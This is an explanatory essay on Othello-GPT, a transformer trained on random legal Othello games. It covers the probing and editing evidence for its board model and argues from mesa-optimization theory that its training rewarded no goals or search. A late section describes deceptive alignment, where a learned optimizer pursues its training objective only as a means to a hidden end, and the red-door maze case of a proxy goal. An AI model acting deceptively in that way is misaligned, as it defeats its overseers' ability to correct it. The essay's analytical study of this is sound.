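# Why a transformer predicting legal moves from random games shows no goals or search

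## What Othello-GPT was trained on and what was found inside it

Othello-GPT is a small neural network that predicts the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello. Kenneth Li, a researcher at Harvard, and five colleagues built it in 2022 to study a dispute about language models in a simpler setting. Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. Some critics held that this training could teach a model only surface correlations between words, while others suspected that a model might come to represent the things the words describe. This is hard to test with ordinary text because nobody can write down the full state of the world it describes. In Othello, the world is a board of 64 squares, and a short program can compute its state from the list of moves.

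Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, reported that Othello-GPT, trained only on lists of moves, had formed an internal representation of the board, and that its predictions depended on that representation. The result soon became a common example in debates about what language models contain. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents it as striking evidence that a model can keep track of a state it never observes, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) analyzes it as a case of a hidden model learned from sequences. People who worry about advanced AI also ask whether trained networks come to hold goals of their own and search for ways to reach them. Othello-GPT is an unusual example for that question because it learned from games in which nobody was trying to win.

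### The game

Two players play Othello on an eight-by-eight board, with columns labelled by letters and rows by numbers. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two black and two white discs on the four centre squares, and Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, a player moves by outflanking, which means placing a disc so that a straight, unbroken line of opposing discs has one of the player's own discs at each end. The line can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The player must then turn over every outflanked disc in every direction, even when it would be better to leave some alone. Players must move if they can outflank a disc, and otherwise they forfeit the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs showing their colour wins.

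In the Federation's sample game, Black opens at C4. This traps the white disc on D4 between two black discs, C4 and E4, and turns it black. White replies at C3, which traps the same disc diagonally between two white discs and turns it white again. The written record of these two turns, "C4, C3", does not include D4, although the disc there has changed colour twice.

Someone following an Othello game by ear can tell immediately which squares have discs on them, but has to work out who owns each disc from the order and position of all the moves so far. Whether the next move is legal depends on who owns which discs.

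### The network and its training

Othello-GPT is a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe as the standard architecture for building large language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information from earlier positions to later ones, and a small network then transforms the vector at each position. Researchers call these intermediate vectors activations. The transformer uses the last vector in the final layer to compute a probability for each possible next token.

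Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine all these computations. If m₁, m₂ and so on are the moves of a game, the loss at turn t is

−log p(mₜ | m₁, …, mₜ₋₁),

which is small when the network gave a high probability to the move that the transcript contains and large when it gave a low one. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, lowers the average loss over all positions in all games by a long series of small changes to the weights.

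Li and colleagues gave the network a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc (the four centre squares start full). The network had 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and used vectors of 512 numbers, for a total of about 25 million weights, which is small for a language model. All the weights started at random values, including the vectors that stand for the squares, so the network began with no information about which squares were neighbours, such as B4 and C4. The input did not include the board, the rules or who had won.

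The researchers trained Othello-GPT on 20 million generated games of legal but otherwise random moves, and generated almost 3.8 million more for validation. They also trained a second version on human championship games. They say the random games reflect "no strategy", and they contrast their aim with that of AlphaZero, whose designers wanted it to win.

*Emergent World Representations* describes the games as produced by "uniformly sampling leaves from the Othello game tree", where a leaf is a finished game. Taken literally, this would make a move more likely when more finished games can follow from it. Later papers describe a simpler procedure, a uniform choice among the legal moves at each turn. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, checked this on a later corpus of synthetic games by grouping the games by their opening moves and comparing what followed with a uniform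 choice. They found no significant departure from uniformity among the well-represented openings. The discrepancy matters little here, since neither procedure depends on who wins.

After training, the network almost always predicted legal moves. On games held out from training, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorisation of transcripts, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games that excluded one of Black's four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was 0.02%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some boards from the missing quarter can also arise through other sequences of moves, but the network's input consists only of moves, and the sequences from that quarter were not in its training data.

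Checking only the top prediction is a lenient test, because a network can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones. It also suits this network poorly, because the network has no reason to rank one legal move above another. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it learns to predict a uniform distribution, so when there are ten legal moves, each gets a probability of about a tenth. Cao and colleagues used a harder test. They had the network generate 1,000 whole games by drawing each move from its own probabilities, and 885 of them were legal from start to finish, which is roughly two illegal moves in every thousand.

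### Reading the board from the activations

Good predictions alone do not show how the network makes them. Li's article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, illustrates this with a parable. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After many games it starts calling out moves itself, nearly all of them legal, though it cannot see the board. It might have picked up superficial patterns in the calls. Then one of the friends finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out in a grid that matches the current position.

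Researchers examined Othello-GPT with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the situation from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. Researchers train it on positions where they know the answer and test it on others. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about the property.

A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the board from traces of the moves, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe more than the network. Li and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activations, did badly, with errors of at least 20% on the trained network and at least about 27% on the untrained one. (Always guessing "empty" gives an error of 47%.) Probes with one additional layer, which can also respond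 to combinations of activations, hardly improved on the linear ones on the untrained network, with errors of around 26%, but their error fell to 1.7% on the trained network.

The nonlinear probes' error rate fell from about 11.3% after the first layer to 4.8% after the third and 1.7% after the seventh, then rose to 4.6% after the last. The network seems to compute the board position over several steps. The same probes failed on the untrained copy, so training must have produced most of what they found.

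A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The network codes each disc as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player about to move, and linear probes for this distinction reach up to 99.6% accuracy. Adding the corresponding vector to the activations changes the predicted moves as reliably as the more elaborate editing method of Li and colleagues, with an average of 0.10 errors against 0.12.

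### Editing the board

A probe can detect information that a network carries but never uses. In the parable, one of the friends tests whether the crow uses the seeds by rearranging them while it looks away. The crow then calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, which shows that it does use them.

Li and colleagues did the same to the activations, a method known as intervention. They gave the network a partial game, chose one square, and changed the activations during the run until the probe reported a different state for that square, white turned to black for example. The change follows the gradient of the probe's own error. If x is the activation vector, B′ the altered board and L the probe's error measured against B′, each step replaces x with

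x − α · ∂L/∂x,

where α sets the size of the step. A single edit in a middle layer tends not to last, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier positions and partly restore the true board. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in each layer from the fourth to the eighth, always at the position of the latest move.

Turning over one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. If the edited board has N legal moves, the test takes the network's N most probable predictions and counts the legal moves missed and the illegal moves included. Over 1,000 cases in which legal play could have produced the position, the edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12. The unedited network made more mistakes because its predictions were for the original board but were scored against the altered one.

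In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no sequence of legal moves can reach. Here the edit cut the average number of mistakes from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network's predictions almost always followed the rules of Othello on the impossible board. This is the more impressive half of the experiment, because no transcript ends in such a position and the network cannot have learned what usually follows it. Researchers have since raised doubts about how coherent the board model is, but the interventions show that the network uses the board information that the probes read.

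Singh and colleagues later described a computation in two stages, in which the first five layers mostly update the network's representation of the board and the sixth and seventh mostly work out the legal moves. They fitted small decision trees to individual neurons, the units within each layer, and found that for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, a compact rule about the board accounts for most of the neuron's activity. A typical rule is "this square is empty, the next one along the diagonal is theirs, and the one after that is mine", which describes a legal move. When they switched off the neurons for one such pattern, predictions of moves that the pattern makes legal got worse by about five to ten times as much as predictions of moves that a different pattern makes legal. More than half of the layer's neurons fit such rules less well.

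Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onward, the network often has the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suspect that simpler shortcuts are enough once few squares remain empty. Edits to the board model worked about as well late in the game as at other points, so the board model still matters then.

Li and colleagues also used interventions to find out which squares matter for a given prediction. They flipped one disc at a time in the network's activations and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. For the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that make the move legal, which hold the discs it would outflank and the player's own disc at the far end. They write that an experienced player who saw maps of these effects might be able to guess the network's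 "goal" without knowing how they had trained it.

### Being optimized and optimizing

"Goal" is used loosely there to mean the task the network was trained to perform, and a network can perform a task well without pursuing anything. Most discussions of this difference now use the vocabulary from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

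Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs rather than on its behaviour. Their example of a system that is not an optimizer is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very effectively but does not search through ways of doing so. A human designer did that search and optimized the cap for holding water. The same applies to most image classifiers, which training has optimized for a low error rate but which generally perform no optimization themselves.

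As a contrast, they point to the best programs for chess, Go and shogi, which programmers have built to search. An Othello program of this type would list the legal moves, work out the boards each could lead to a few turns later, score those boards by their estimated chance of winning, and play the move that scores best.

Training a neural network is a search through possible settings of its weights. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer and the quantity it improves the base objective. They argue that the trained network might sometimes run a search of its own, because searching is a good way to do the task. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and the objective it searches with the mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly. Training selects whatever objective leads to good results on the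 training data, and this may differ from the base objective in ways that appear only in new situations. That possible mismatch is why mesa-optimizers matter to AI safety researchers.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that there is "no general and precise definition of 'optimizer'", which makes it hard to judge whether a given network is one. They also leave open whether a system needs search to pursue a coherent aim, and whether search would be enough. Goals and search are therefore worth considering separately, even though a mesa-optimizer by definition has both.

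In these terms, the base optimizer of Othello-GPT is gradient descent, and the base objective is accurate prediction of the next move in a random legal game. Training optimized the network for that objective, but neither its 0.01% error rate nor the way its predictions follow edited boards shows whether the network itself optimizes for anything. In his parable, Li allows that the crow may have no idea "what makes a good move". Still, the network keeps a working record of the position, which an Othello program that searched for good moves would also need. What, if anything, does the board model imply about goals or search?

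## The case that random legal games reward no planning

One answer is that it implies nothing, because Othello-GPT learned from games in which planning was of no use. Most of this argument already exists in pieces, as remarks that researchers made while discussing something else. Put together with as few gaps as possible, it runs like this:

1. Gradient descent adjusted the network's weights only to lower the loss on the next move in the transcripts.
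2. The program that generated the transcripts picked each move at random from the legal ones, giving every legal move the same chance.
3. The best possible prediction of the next move therefore depends only on which moves are legal, and the board state settles that.
4. Working out the legal moves does not involve considering later positions or ranking one legal move above another. A ranking that influenced the predictions would make them less accurate.
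5. Gradient descent produces the means to plan, or to pursue an objective, only where they lower the loss.
6. Training therefore gave Othello-GPT a reason to track the board and no reason to plan or to aim at any outcome of the game. A network without goals or search would contain a board model anyway, so finding one is no evidence of either.

Premises 1 to 4 describe the task, and arithmetic or the training data can confirm them. Premise 5 is a general claim about training and is easier to doubt, since a network may form features it does not need to predict the next move.

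Premise 2 comes partly from Li and colleagues, who note that they did not explicitly train the network to play well or to win. Much of premise 3 comes from Li's article for The Gradient, where he calls the board state a "sufficient statistic" of the moves so far, meaning that someone who knows the board learns nothing more about the next move from knowing how the game got there. Nanda has described the point of Othello-GPT as playing legal moves, not good ones. He and his colleagues contrast its objective with that of AlphaZero, which learned to choose strategic moves that win games. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), which trained a similar network on the same data, observes that the games include legal but poor moves and concludes that the training involved no long-term strategy. Premise 5 draws on Hubinger and colleagues, who wrote three years before Othello-GPT existed.

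None of these sources gives the whole argument. Li's group wanted to know whether a network can learn more than surface statistics, and random play had a practical advantage for that purpose. A commenter on *Large language models learn to represent the world*, an early LessWrong discussion of the result, explained that strong players never make many of the moves that the rules allow, so their games leave the exact rules in doubt, whereas random games show much more clearly which moves are legal.

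### The best possible prediction

Let s stand for a position, meaning the board together with whose turn it is, and A(s) for the set of legal moves there, with |A(s)| for their number. Under premise 2, each legal move has a probability of 1/|A(s)| of coming next, and every other move has a probability of zero. If the network gives move m a probability of q(m), its average loss at this position is

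−(1/|A(s)|) · Σ log q(m), summed over the legal moves m.

The network has a total probability of one to distribute. Any share that goes to illegal moves is wasted. Among the legal moves, an even split is best, because the logarithm flattens out as its argument grows, so that raising one probability gains less than lowering another by the same amount loses. The best prediction is therefore

q(m) = 1/|A(s)| for every legal move,

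and its average loss is log |A(s)|. No amount of training can bring the loss below this, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the random choice itself.

In the sample game from the previous section, Black has four legal opening moves, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/4. The lowest possible loss is therefore log 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). After Black opens at C4, White's only remaining disc is on E5, so every line that White closes must have that disc at one end. There are three such lines, through D5, D4 and E4, and they end on C5, C3 and E3. The best prediction gives each of these moves a probability of 1/3, for a loss of about 1.10 nats.

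*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) notes that the number of legal moves generally rises from there, then falls as the board fills up. In *The maximum number of legal moves of Othello in reachable positions*, Takizawa used automated solvers to prove that no position reachable by legal play has more than 33. Even with 33 legal moves, the ideal predictor gives each one about 3%, for a loss of about 3.5 nats.

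The formula does not refer to corners, the number of discs each player has, or any position after the next move. A world champion could do no better at this task than a beginner who knew the rules and kept careful track of the board.

The order of the earlier moves does not appear in it either. Two games that reach the same board by different routes, with the same player to move, require the same prediction. A network can make that prediction if it can work out s and then A(s), so a board model would be useful. Predicting moves in random legal games requires only the rules, but a program that plays Othello well needs more. The documentation of Egaroucid, an Othello-playing program, describes an implementation of the rules as something every such program needs, and lists a search algorithm and an evaluation function as separate parts.

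### What a preference for good moves would cost

Suppose that a position has eight legal moves and that the network has somehow identified the strongest. It gives that move a probability of 0.3 and each of the others 0.1. The strong move comes up in one game out of eight, and then the network's loss is about 0.875 nats lower than under an even split. In the other seven games out of eight, the loss is about 0.223 nats higher. On average the preference costs

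(7 × 0.223 − 0.875) / 8 ≈ 0.086 nats.

For comparison, a network that spread its predictions evenly over the legal moves but put 2% of the total probability on illegal ones would add only about 0.02 nats to its loss. A mild preference for good play thus raises the loss about four times as much. An equally strong preference for bad moves would raise it by exactly the same amount, because good moves are no more likely than bad ones in the training data.

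Training would work against such a preference directly. The final layer of the transformer computes a score for each move, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The average loss changes with the score of move m at the rate

q(m) − p(m),

where p(m) is the true probability of the move. In the example this is 0.3 − 0.125 = 0.175 for the strong move and 0.1 − 0.125 = −0.025 for each of the others. Gradient descent changes each score in the direction that reduces the loss, so it pushes the strong move's score down and the other seven up. A single game does not show this clearly, because the update raises the score of whichever move the transcript happens to contain. Over millions of games the random part averages out and the pressure towards an even split remains.

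The trained network's predictions are consistent with this calculation. In the positions that Nanda examined, the log probabilities of legal moves were very close together, at around −2, while those of illegal moves were around −11. A value of −2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.135, roughly an even split among seven or eight moves. Illegal moves each received a probability of less than 2 in 100,000. These values agree with the uniform distribution that Singh and colleagues reported. If Othello-GPT computes which moves are good, the result does not noticeably affect its predictions.

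Those predictions are not perfect. Cao and colleagues measured the probability that the network gives to illegal moves at each point in 1,000 games and found that it grows with the number of moves played, reaching 7.1% at the 58th. That error adds about 0.07 nats to the loss. The network could therefore still improve late in the game, but the improvement would come from separating legal moves from illegal ones more accurately, and skill at Othello would not help with that.

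A network of the same design does learn a preference when the training data contains one. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin first trained a copy of Othello-GPT on 5 million games in which both players picked moves uniformly at random. He then generated another 5 million games biased towards one corner of the board. 80% of the time, the players took the legal move that came first in a ranking of squares starting from that corner, and the other 20% of the time they picked any legal move at random.

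With eight legal moves, the preferred one now has a probability of 0.825 and each of the others 0.025. An even split would still give a loss of 2.08 nats, while a network that learned the preference could reach about 0.80. The network that Baldwin trained on these games learned the bias, and in an example he shows, its predictions favoured the correct corner within the first three moves. Both networks predicted legal moves 99.8% of the time on their own kind of game. The original Othello-GPT therefore makes even predictions because of the games it learned from, not because it is unable to favour some moves over others. Baldwin's experiment does not test planning, though, because a network can follow a fixed ranking of squares without considering any future position.

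### Two ways to draw a random game

The argument so far depends on premise 2, which conflicts with the phrase "uniformly sampling leaves" of the game tree in *Emergent World Representations*. Taken literally, that phrase means that every complete game is equally likely, rather than every legal move at each turn. Neither sampling method involves trying to win, but if complete games are equally likely, looking ahead could improve the predictions.

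Let L(s) be the number of different ways in which the game can continue from position s to its end. If all complete games are equally likely, then the probability of move m at s is the share of those continuations that begin with m:

p(m | s) = L(s after m) / L(s).

Moves that lead to larger parts of the game tree are more likely. To predict their probabilities correctly, a network would have to estimate how many games follow each legal move.

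A small game tree shows the effect. Suppose a position has two legal moves, a and b. After a, the opponent has three legal moves, each of which ends the game. After b, the game can finish in only one way. If the generator samples uniformly from the legal moves, each move has probability 0.5. If it samples uniformly from the four complete games, a has probability 0.75 and b has 0.25, because three of the games begin with a. The table gives the average loss in nats for a predictor that uses only the list of legal moves and for one that also uses the number of continuations after each move.

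| How the generator picks | Predictor that gives 0.5 and 0.5 | Predictor that gives 0.75 and 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly among legal moves | 0.693 | 0.837 |
| Uniformly among complete games | 0.693 | 0.562 |

Counting continuations lowers the loss by 0.131 nats in games drawn by the leaf method but raises it by 0.144 nats in games drawn move by move.

Under leaf sampling, look-ahead would improve a model's predictions even though neither player had a goal. A continuation in which Black loses every disc adds as much to L as one in which Black wins. Counting continuations would not be search in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, since it does not select a best one, but it would still require some information about positions that have not yet occurred.

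The board state would also remain a sufficient statistic, because L(s) depends only on the board and whose turn it is. Li's remark is therefore true under both methods and cannot by itself rule out look-ahead. Even when the board contains all the relevant information, extracting it may take a lot of computation. In premise 3, little computation is needed because moves are chosen uniformly from the legal ones.

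Leaf-sampled games would give a network a reason to look ahead but would not guarantee that it did. Near the end of a game, with two or three squares empty, the continuations are few enough to list. In the opening, there are far too many for a network of this size to count, so it would have to estimate their number. One reasonable estimate is the number of moves the opponent would have after a candidate move, which involves working out the board as it would stand after that move. Cruder habits, such as favouring certain squares, might capture part of the benefit without any look-ahead. Because the outcome is uncertain, someone might want to generate leaf-sampled games deliberately as an experiment.

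The instructions released with the code direct users to download the synthetic games but do not explain how Li and colleagues drew them. The original instructions are retained in *othello-gpt-probing*, a modified copy of the code.

Later descriptions agree that the moves in the training games were chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones. Nanda and colleagues, who worked with the weights that Li and colleagues released, write that the valid moves are "uniformly chosen". Cao and colleagues describe the games as "uniform-random legal play". Baldwin's copy is less informative about the original games because he generated his own.

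The original network's predictions are better evidence than any description. If Li and colleagues had trained it on leaf-sampled games, the most accurate predictions would have been uneven, often heavily so, and a network that learned even a rough version of the pattern would have given some legal moves noticeably more probability than others. Nanda instead found nearly equal values. A network of the same design easily learned Baldwin's corner preference, which makes it less likely that the original network simply failed to learn an uneven pattern.

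The phrase in the paper is probably loose wording. A program that plays random moves until the game ends does reach a leaf of the game tree. It reaches some leaves more often than others, because a game that passes through positions with few legal moves is more likely than one that passes through positions with many. Premise 2 is very probably correct. If it were wrong, the data would still contain no reason to play to win, but the claim that it contains no reason to look ahead would fail.

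### When search would pay

According to Premise 5, training produces search only where search lowers the loss. Hubinger and colleagues' simplest example of a task that does not meet this condition is tic-tac-toe. A network can play it perfectly by learning a short set of rules, so training does not need to produce a mesa-optimizer.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that in chess, Go and shogi, by contrast, search is attractive because the environment is diverse and branching. Without search, a network has to learn rules of thumb that work in every position it might encounter. A network that searches only has to find a good move in the current position, and it can do so even if nothing like that position appeared in training.

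Like chess, Othello has a large game tree, and random games constantly lead to unfamiliar positions. But search is useful only if what happens further along the branches affects the score. In a chess program trained to win, it does, because a move is good or bad depending on the replies to it. Othello-GPT is scored on how accurately it predicts the next move, and a legal move has the same probability whether it leads to a strong position or a losing one, so the prediction task never requires looking ahead.

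Hubinger and colleagues also offer a formula for when search pays. They measure what they call optimization power in bits, where one bit is enough to cut the set of candidate policies in half. Training has a total of P bits to spend, roughly in proportion to its number of steps. The environment consists of N different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network's behaviour directly, in which case it must divide them among the N situations. Or it can spend f(x) bits on giving the network the ability to do x bits of optimization for itself, all of which the network can then apply to whatever situation it is in. The best amount of internal optimization is

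x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ],

that is, the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible, provided that f(x) is no greater than P.

As an invented example, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With two situations, tuning alone gives 50 bits per situation, and the best mixture of tuning and search, at x = 1, gives 50.5, so search adds very little. With ten situations, tuning alone gives 10 bits and the best mixture, at x = 5, gives 12.5. With twenty, tuning alone gives 5 bits, while putting everything into search gives 10. The more varied the environment, the more it helps to let the network do its own optimizing. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions and present it as the sketch of an argument.

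Two of the formula's assumptions fail for random legal Othello games. The first is that different positions require different policies. One rule about outflanking determines the legal moves in every position, so counting each position as a separate situation would make N enormous and the formula would wrongly favor as much search as possible. The second, more fundamental assumption is in the final + x, which treats every bit of optimization the network does for itself as improving its performance. We can replace that term with c · x, where c measures how much searching for good moves helps the score. Hubinger and colleagues in effect set c to 1, but c is 0 for predicting uniformly random moves. The expression is then largest at x = 0, however large N is, because any bits spent on the ability to search are taken away from tuning.

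Another argument for expecting search is that it can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn of one long maze, so a training process that favours simple networks might arrive at the general method even if it only ever used a single maze. Transcripts of random Othello games also have a compact description, but it consists of the rule for outflanking and an equal chance of each legal move, with no search. The choices themselves are random, so no method can compress them.

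Othello-GPT may not even have found the compact version of the rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, presents evidence that the network computes the board with many independent heuristics, each limited to a small part of the board. Lin and colleagues could not rule out a concise algorithm operating alongside these heuristics, but their best guess was that there is none. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that when a model takes far more computation to train than to run, training will generally do most of the optimizing and leave behind a network of finely tuned heuristics.

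The network's design is also evidence against search. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need 60 layers, one for each move of the longest game, to update the board one move at a time within a single prediction. Othello-GPT has eight, and the first five mostly work on the current board, which leaves few layers for examining several moves ahead. This limit would apply whatever games the network learned from, so it supports the conclusion independently of the argument about random games.

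A critic might object to premise 4 that finding the legal moves is itself a search, since one can go through the empty squares, test each against the rule for outflanking, and keep those that pass. A loose reading of the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* might cover this, with legality as the objective. But that reading would also cover an image classifier, which scores every possible label and reports the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are in general not optimizers. The test for one square also does not depend on the results for the others, so a network can run all the tests in parallel and never has to compare one legal move with another.

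## The objection that a training objective does not settle what forms inside

Premise 5 of the argument is that gradient descent produces the means to plan or pursue an objective only where they lower the loss. But the loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, so two networks that give the same probabilities in every training position have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. A critic can therefore accept premises 1 to 4 and still deny that they settle what is inside Othello-GPT.

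As an extreme case, take a network that predicts random legal games perfectly, and add neurons that work out which player is ahead and which move would help that player most. If no weight carries the result to the final layer, the predictions and the loss stay the same. Gradient descent on that loss would therefore not change the added weights, though many training procedures also penalize large weights, which would slowly shrink them. Gradient descent would not have built these neurons, but a low loss does not rule them out.

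Hubinger and colleagues use evolution, only as an analogy, to illustrate the gap between selection and internal structure. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, follow inherited heuristics. Humans also pursue goals, and some of those goals, such as not having children, work against passing on their genes.

They also give an example from machine learning. A designer rewards an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and during training every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward, so training does not favor one over the other. The two agents behave differently only later, in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

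This example depends on a coincidence, because seeking red things was a good way to reach doors. In random legal games, there is no such coincidence between trying to win and lowering the loss. If a network aimed to win and that aim affected its predictions, it would predict worse than a network with no aim. The objectives that fit the training data, such as giving equal probability to every move that outflanks a disc, restate the prediction task.

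Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer models the base objective and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Such a network could fit the data whatever its ultimate goal, but it would need to represent the criterion by which training selects it and what doing well on that criterion would achieve. This is a serious possibility for a system trained on a great deal of text about the world, but Othello-GPT has only received lists of moves.

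### What Othello-GPT "cares about"

Nanda encountered a version of this objection in 2023, when he published an informal account of his work on Othello-GPT. He wrote that playing legal moves was literally the only thing the network "cares about", to explain why it uses so much of its capacity to represent the board. The representation he found takes up two dimensions per square, or 128 of the 512 dimensions in the activations, and a network with no other task has room for that.

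A commenter replied that this was probably roughly true, but that nobody knew it to be strictly true. Training a network to predict legal moves does not guarantee that its internal goals, or the way it generalizes, will match that task. Nanda answered that the claim seemed uncontroversial for a small model on an algorithmic task, especially since the training games were made of uniformly random moves. He could not see such a network caring about anything else, though he noted that "care" is not well defined. He agreed that the same claim about GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, would be dubious.

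Nanda then said he was open to a weaker wording, that Adam (the version of gradient descent that trained the network) "only cares about playing legal moves" and that this is probably the only thing Othello-GPT is "trying" to do. The commenter was happy with that.

The new wording separates two claims that the original merged. The first, about what Adam "cares about", is premise 1, and anyone can confirm it from the training code. The second, about what Othello-GPT is trying to do, concerns the finished network. Nanda qualified it with "probably" and supported it by citing the network's size and the simplicity of its task.

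The simplicity of Othello-GPT's task is a better reason than its small size to doubt that it has goals or search, because a simple task limits what training could have produced. Othello-GPT is small for a language model, but *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* raises the concern that it is much too large for Othello, since a network of the same size can learn chess, which has a vastly larger game tree. Any spare capacity would leave room for things the task does not require.

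Li and colleagues also use the word "goal" when discussing the maps that show which squares matter for a predicted move. In an article for The Gradient, Li writes that an Othello player who looks at the maps can understand the network's "goal, to make legal moves". Hubinger and colleagues would call this the network's purpose, and they reserve "goal" for what a system itself optimizes for, if anything. They also define a system's behavioural objective as whatever its behaviour appears to optimize, and remark that even a brick arguably has one.

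The maps can establish at most a purpose or a behavioural objective, because a program that only checked each empty square for outflanked discs would produce the same maps. The abstract of *Emergent World Representations* uses a plainer phrase, "the task of predicting legal moves", and readers can take "goal" to mean that throughout without losing any meaning.

### How a network learns what the next move does not require

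Knowing how training can produce features that have no immediate use makes the commenter's worry easier to assess. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* and apply it to Othello. They define a feature as anything that can be read off with a weighted sum of the activations at a particular layer and position in the sequence. They call a feature useless for next-token prediction if an optimal predictor could do without it.

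In Othello, the useless features are the squares that don't affect which moves are legal now. Suppose it is Black's turn, and on the short diagonal A3–B2–C1, A3 is empty and B2 holds a black disc. Black cannot outflank anything along this diagonal by playing at A3, whatever is on C1. If no other line through C1 affects Black's legal moves, a perfect predictor can ignore that square. C1 may matter on the next turn, because a white disc there would let White play at A3 and flip the disc on B2.

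Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which such a feature can form. In direct learning, the feature improves the prediction of the next move, so training strengthens it. In pre-caching, the feature improves a later prediction, which is possible because attention lets later positions read the activations at earlier ones. In circuit sharing, a feature forms at one position because it is useful at another. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so if training produces weights that compute the colour of C1 on turns when it matters, those weights also compute it on turns when it does not.

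They make this precise by dividing up the gradient. Let r be the activations at position i in some layer, and Lⱼ the loss on the prediction made at position j. Write ∇Lⱼ for the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights, and ∇Lⱼ* for the gradient computed as if r were a constant, which removes every path that runs through r. The three components are

direct = ∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*

pre-cached = Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*), summed over the positions j after i

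shared = Σ ∇Lⱼ*, summed over all positions j.

When we add the three components, the starred terms for position i and all later positions cancel. For positions before i, the starred and ordinary gradients are the same, because later positions in this kind of transformer cannot influence earlier predictions. The three components therefore sum to the full gradient of the loss, so they account for everything the loss contributes to training.

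Rofin and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial tasks. They prevented pre-caching by blocking the gradients that run from later losses back to earlier positions. They prevented circuit sharing by using one set of weights for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest. In one task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated the token that had been most frequent in the first. Tracking that token doesn't help a network predict the first half, but it is essential for predicting the second. Networks trained with both mechanisms blocked represented the token least reliably during the first half, and restoring either mechanism improved the representation.

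A harder task required the network to find the tokens that had most often followed the letter A. Networks without pre-caching could not learn it. The solution takes two layers of attention. The first layer marks the tokens that come after an A, and the second uses those marks. The marks do not help the prediction at the position where the network makes them.

### Squares that do not affect the next move

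Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on randomly generated Othello games and fitted linear probes for the state of each square. In every layer, the probes were more accurate for squares that affect the next legal moves than for squares that do not, and the gap widened in deeper layers.

To find out why, they trained the network again from the same starting weights, with the games in the same order. At each step they measured how far each component of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation of the squares, and they added up these contributions over all of training. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals. A positive total means the component helped build the representation.

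| Component of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, direct learning makes no detectable contribution, as the theory predicts. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both help, and circuit sharing probably contributes more, although the two intervals just overlap. The combined influence is clearly smaller than for squares that matter immediately. Rofin and colleagues think this explains why other researchers had found the board model fragile, especially at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves.

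This result partly supports the critic, because it shows that premise 5 is false, even for a network trained on random legal games, if it means that training builds only what the next prediction needs. The premise has to mean instead that training builds a feature when the feature, or the machinery that computes it, lowers the loss at some position in some game.

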